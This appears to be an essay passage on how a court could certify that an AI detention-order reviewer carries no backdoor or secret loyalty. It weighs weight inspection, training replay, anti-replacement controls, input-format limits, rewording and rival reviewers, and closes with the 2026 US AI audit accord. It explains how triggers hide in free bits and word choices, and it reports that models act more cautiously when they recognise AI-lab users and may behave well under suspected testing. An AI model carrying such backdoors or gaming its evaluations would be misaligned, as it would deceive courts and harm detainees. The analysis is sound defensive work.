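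The public has to trust the people who drew the sample and decided the right answers, and trust that the reviewer didn't treat test orders differently from real ones. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A court should therefore send its test orders through the same office and in the same format as real orders.

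Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right about a secret mark, because samples of real decisions can include marked orders, which invented test cases almost never contain, but only after an official has started using the mark. If an official used it five times in a year and judges re-examined a random tenth of all approvals, they would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

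### "We examined the weights"

Inspectors who have the weights can rule out particular kinds of backdoor with a stated reliability. They can look for an exposed signature circuit or an obfuscated component, and run scanners for poisoned phrases. A useful certificate would state each kind they looked for and how often their method finds it.

The court could measure how often inspectors miss backdoors. One team would plant backdoors in some copies of the reviewer and mix these with clean copies, and the inspectors would try to identify the altered ones. If the team planted 20 backdoors and the inspectors found them all without flagging any clean copies, the court could be 95% confident that the inspectors miss fewer than 14% of backdoors of the same kind. The result wouldn't apply to kinds that the first team hadn't thought of.

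Forethought recommends research in this form, with the two teams taking turns to improve their methods. It adds that attackers may have a very strong advantage if they can practise against the auditors' techniques, so companies should perhaps keep some details secret. Secrecy is awkward for a public certificate, because the people who rely on it will want to know what the inspectors did, but the next contractor will also read any description the inspectors publish. The court could publish the detection rates and let the detainees' lawyers examine the methods under a duty of confidentiality.

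Even if the inspection is carried out perfectly, the certificate can't rule out backdoors that inspectors can't detect from the weights, or any that nobody has invented a test for. The public must trust the inspectors' skill as well as their honesty. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. He also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors can find out in an afternoon whether the people who built the reviewer can explain an odd component.

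### "We verified its training"

A complete replay of training, using random numbers that several parties generated jointly, rules out circuits added after training and backdoors that depend on choosing the starting weights. No inspection of the finished weights can rule out all of these. The certificate does not rule out poisoned data, a malicious training recipe or a base model with an unknown history.

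It also changes whom the public must trust. The contractor's honesty matters less, and only one party to the random draw has to be honest. But people still have to read the recipe and the data, and the public must trust that they understood both.

Under Kaneko's lemma, anyone with enough labelled examples can learn a rule that poisoning installed. The lemma also covers a common later stage of training, in which people or programs compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the final model to score well on those predictions. If the secret rule enters only through the comparisons, and someone could compute the comparisons from labelled examples, the whole process still counts as learning from labels. The court can therefore apply the same theory to this stage, provided it has the record of the comparisons.

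The lemma doesn't cover a reviewer that consults an outside service. Kaneko treats that case as a problem of controlling the network connection. A certificate of training should therefore come with either a statement that the reviewer runs without outside connections or a list of the services it uses.

### Wrong answers that need no trigger

The backdoor theorems don't cover an always-active loyalty, because it has no key and changes the answers to ordinary orders. If it changes one answer in a thousand, a tester who knows the right answers will probably see a changed one within 3,000 orders. This holds under any hardness assumption, because the tester can observe the difference directly.

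But a wrong answer is easier to see than to explain, because every model makes ordinary mistakes, so the court would have to look for a pattern. Suppose half the unlawful orders in a sample concern government critics, and the reviewer wrongly approves 40 orders from the whole sample. If its mistakes had nothing to do with politics, the chance that 30 or more of those 40 concerned critics would be about one in a thousand.

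Ordinary use can also expose a pattern. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A more capable model might hide its preference better. Forethought worries about a model that constantly pursues a hidden goal, using its full understanding of its situation. Such a model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Its skill would make it hard to catch, so the difficulty could change with every generation of models and auditing tools.

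A bad rule that the government teaches openly does not meet the definition of a backdoor. Suppose published guidance says that belonging to a banned trade union is sufficient grounds for detention, and the training labels follow it. The honest training algorithm then produces a reviewer that approves detention orders on those grounds, so there is no cleaner model to compare it with. The reviewer could pass its tests, contain no suspicious circuit and have a perfect training record, and still approve those orders. However, lawyers can read the guidance and challenge it in court, which they can't do with a secret mark.

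### When someone can replace the certified model

A certificate for a file of weights is worth little if the ministry can run a different file. Forethought's January 2026 note on data poisoning, which it describes as rough, distinguishes three levels of protection:

- Under Plan A, the company prevents anyone from replacing a widely used model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. It also audits the finished model and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data.
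- Under Plan B, it prevents replacement and audits the finished model, but doesn't track the data.
- Under Plan C, it only audits the finished model.

In January, Forethought suspected that frontier AI companies were at the level of Plan C. At that level, an attacker doesn't need a backdoor, because it is probably easier to fine-tune or prompt another model to be disloyal and deploy it without an audit. Better machine-learning techniques can't prevent this, because it is a problem of ordinary security. One extra line in the detention reviewer's standing instructions might be enough to make it disloyal, even if its weights were exactly the ones the court had certified.

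Plan B makes the audit relevant to the model in use, but the auditors face an attacker who could have chosen any password as the trigger. Forethought expects this plan to be insufficient in the end and lists ways to help the auditors. They could have more computing power than the attacker, make their changes after the attacker has finished, or know which bad behaviour to look for. A court would already know which behaviour to look for, since its greatest fear is that the model will approve unlawful orders.

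The data record that Plan A adds lets the company remove suspicious examples before training, or use them afterwards to guide the audit. Data generated partway through training remain a danger, because someone with access to the half-trained weights might design examples that look harmless but push the model in a chosen direction. Forethought suggests admitting such data only if the company has tracked and vetted their origin.

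Plan A is still weaker than a full proof of training. It addresses data poisoning, so it doesn't require anyone to control the random numbers or review the recipe. A model with a secret direction in its starting weights could pass all three of the plan's checks, so a court should add both requirements.

To prevent replacement, the court could require a chip to sign each decision together with a fingerprint of the weights, the standing instructions and the surrounding software. This works only if the ministry can't tamper with the chip. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar check to show that the model in use is the one that was evaluated.

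*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip, in the kind of tamper-proof enclosure that Scher and Thiergart describe. A developer could encrypt a model so that only approved devices could run it, and only with specified safeguards in place. The processor might also stop running after a few months unless its owner installed a security update. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

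No chip can force officials to use it, so a ministry could leave the certified machine running and send its orders to another one. The law would have to void any order without a valid signature from the certified machine, and prison governors would have to check the signature before admitting anyone.

### "Safeguards at use limit any exception"

This certificate describes the most that a backdoor in the reviewer could achieve, without claiming whether one exists. For example, an approval might expire after three days unless a judge confirmed it at a hearing with the detainee present. A backdoor could then take away three days of someone's freedom, however well the contractor had hidden it. The country would need enough judges to hold a hearing for every detention, and a judge who always followed the reviewer would provide no protection.

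Inspectors do most of their work once, but the public must trust the people who operate the safeguards for as long as the reviewer is in use. A safeguard can also weaken gradually, for instance when a busy office starts skipping a step.

Forethought suggests a safeguard that needs no extra staff. The defenders would train into the model several passwords that trigger bad behaviour, along with a master password that overrides them all. They would include the master password in every prompt and hope that it also overrides the attacker's unknown password. This research idea has no results yet. It would probably do nothing against a signature circuit that takes over after the rest of the network has computed its answer.

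The three measures below are inferences from the theorems and experiments described above. A court would need to test them on real orders before relying on them.

### Forms with few free bits

A trigger has to fit somewhere in the order. Suppose the facts fix every part of the form except a 12-digit case number, which the official can choose. There are 10¹² such numbers, which gives an attacker about 40 free bits. The attacker's signature could therefore be at most 40 bits long, and testers can find a signature that short by trying about 10¹² values.

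The testers would take one unlawful order and run the reviewer on it with every possible case number. If the reviewer always refused, they would have proved that no case number gets this order approved. This would hold for any mechanism, even an obfuscated one. The search would also rule out any case-number backdoor that worked on every order, but an exception limited to certain detainees or charges could still go undetected.

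At a million runs per second, the search would take about 12 days. If each run cost a hundredth of a cent, the search would cost about $100 million for one order. With 20 free bits, it would take about a million runs and cost about $105, so the court could repeat it for thousands of orders. The cheapest solution is for the court's registry to assign the case number at random, which leaves the official no free bits in that number.

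Free bits are easy to overlook. An official who can list 20 exhibits in any sequence has about 61 free bits, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences. A clerk can remove them by sorting the exhibits by date. The reviewer must also retain nothing from one order to the next. Otherwise, an official could spread a 512-bit signature across 13 orders with 40 free bits each.

Free text is the main weakness. If the writer can choose between two equally natural wordings in each sentence, 512 sentences can encode a full signature. That is about 25 pages, which isn't unusual for a case file. Scanned pages can encode far more.

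A court could ban both, but a strict form has a serious drawback for detainees. Someone with an unusual defence may find no box for it, and the reviewer will then decide the case without the fact that matters most. A reasonable compromise might be to let the detainee's side write freely and restrict only the officials who request the detention. The court would then have to prevent officials from slipping a mark into the detainee's statement, for instance by letting a lawyer submit it directly.

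### Rewording the order

If the file must contain free text, a language model from a different supplier could reword it before the reviewer reads it, using random choices that the official couldn't predict. This would destroy most marks made of typos, synonyms or punctuation.

The court could make several reworded versions and require the reviewer to approve them all. If a mark had an independent 10% chance of surviving each rewording, it would have a 0.1% chance of surviving three. An attacker could counter this by repeating the mark throughout the file or using an error-tolerant code, as with the noise defences.

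A trigger in the meaning of the text would survive rewording. Suppose the exception applies whenever the file mentions a red bicycle, a broken watch and a delayed train. A faithful rewording has to keep all three, because the rewriting program can't establish that they are irrelevant. Deleting irrelevant details would help, but somebody would have to decide which details are irrelevant.

Rewording can also change the case. "He was seen near the station" is weaker evidence than "he was at the station", and a fluent rewrite might turn one into the other. An error like this in one order out of 200 would affect 50 of the 10,000 orders each year. The detainee's lawyer should therefore see both texts and be able to object. Comparing them would also be a check on the rewriting program, which could have its own backdoor that strengthened the evidence whenever the input contained a mark.

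### Approval by rival models

Alternatively, parties with opposed interests could train separate reviewers. The government, the bar association and a human-rights commission might each have one trained, and an order would take effect only if all three reviewers approved it. A secret mark in the government's model would then be useless unless the other two also responded to it.

Agreement among the three reviewing models is much weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. If each model wrongly approved 1% of unlawful orders and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve only one unlawful order in a million. But if half of each model's mistakes were on orders that the other two also got wrong, all three would approve about 1 in 200.

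The three reviewers may well fail together, because the parties might all fine-tune the same open base model and inherit its backdoor, or train on the same archive of past decisions. If a ministry had added marked orders to that archive, it would have poisoned all three reviewers. Each party could have its own lawyers relabel the 50,000 orders, which would take about 15 person-years in total. Even then, a trigger for one model might work on another by accident, as some of Eggen and colleagues' marks did on clean image networks.

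Requiring unanimity also makes it harder to approve lawful orders. If each reviewer wrongly refused 2% of them, independently, at least one would refuse 5.9%. Out of 10,000 lawful orders, about 590 would go to a judge, compared with 200 under a single reviewer. Each party would also gain a secret veto, because it could train its reviewer to refuse orders against its friends. A two-out-of-three vote would remove the veto and reduce wrong refusals to about 12, but two parties could then collude to detain someone. Since the reviewers are meant to prevent unlawful detention, unanimity with a quick hearing for disputed orders seems better, at least while judges can handle the extra cases.

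### The auditors due by 31 December

Outside audits of AI companies are about to become more common in the United States. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its four layers of control. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks this monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees the results. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

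The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

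The White House says the auditors will "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord describes their job more narrowly. An auditor who finds that a company's controls work is making a claim about the company's procedures. That claim is closest to the certificate about safeguards, and it could be true even if one of the company's models had a hidden exception that the controls weren't designed to find.

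Neither the timetable nor Mascellino's summary mentions a right to see weights, training data or random numbers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope or assess controls it helped design, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. The gaps Desai describes are real, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

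In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much more access, with outside evaluators placed inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would see about as much as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding it merely disliked. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that sharing an office with the staff would be "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and that decisions about what to remove would be political and commercial. For a certificate of training, the exception for proprietary information could matter most, because a company is likely to regard its training recipe and data as proprietary.

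Auditors could still answer some of the questions a court would ask, without any advance in cryptography. They could find out who can replace a model or its prompt after an audit, whether the company records all its training data, and who chooses the random numbers. These questions concern controls, so they would fit the accord if the companies included them in the standards due in January. If the detention reviewer's contractor builds on a model from one of the six companies, the answers would help the court judge that base model. The contractor's own data, fine-tuning and software would need a separate audit.
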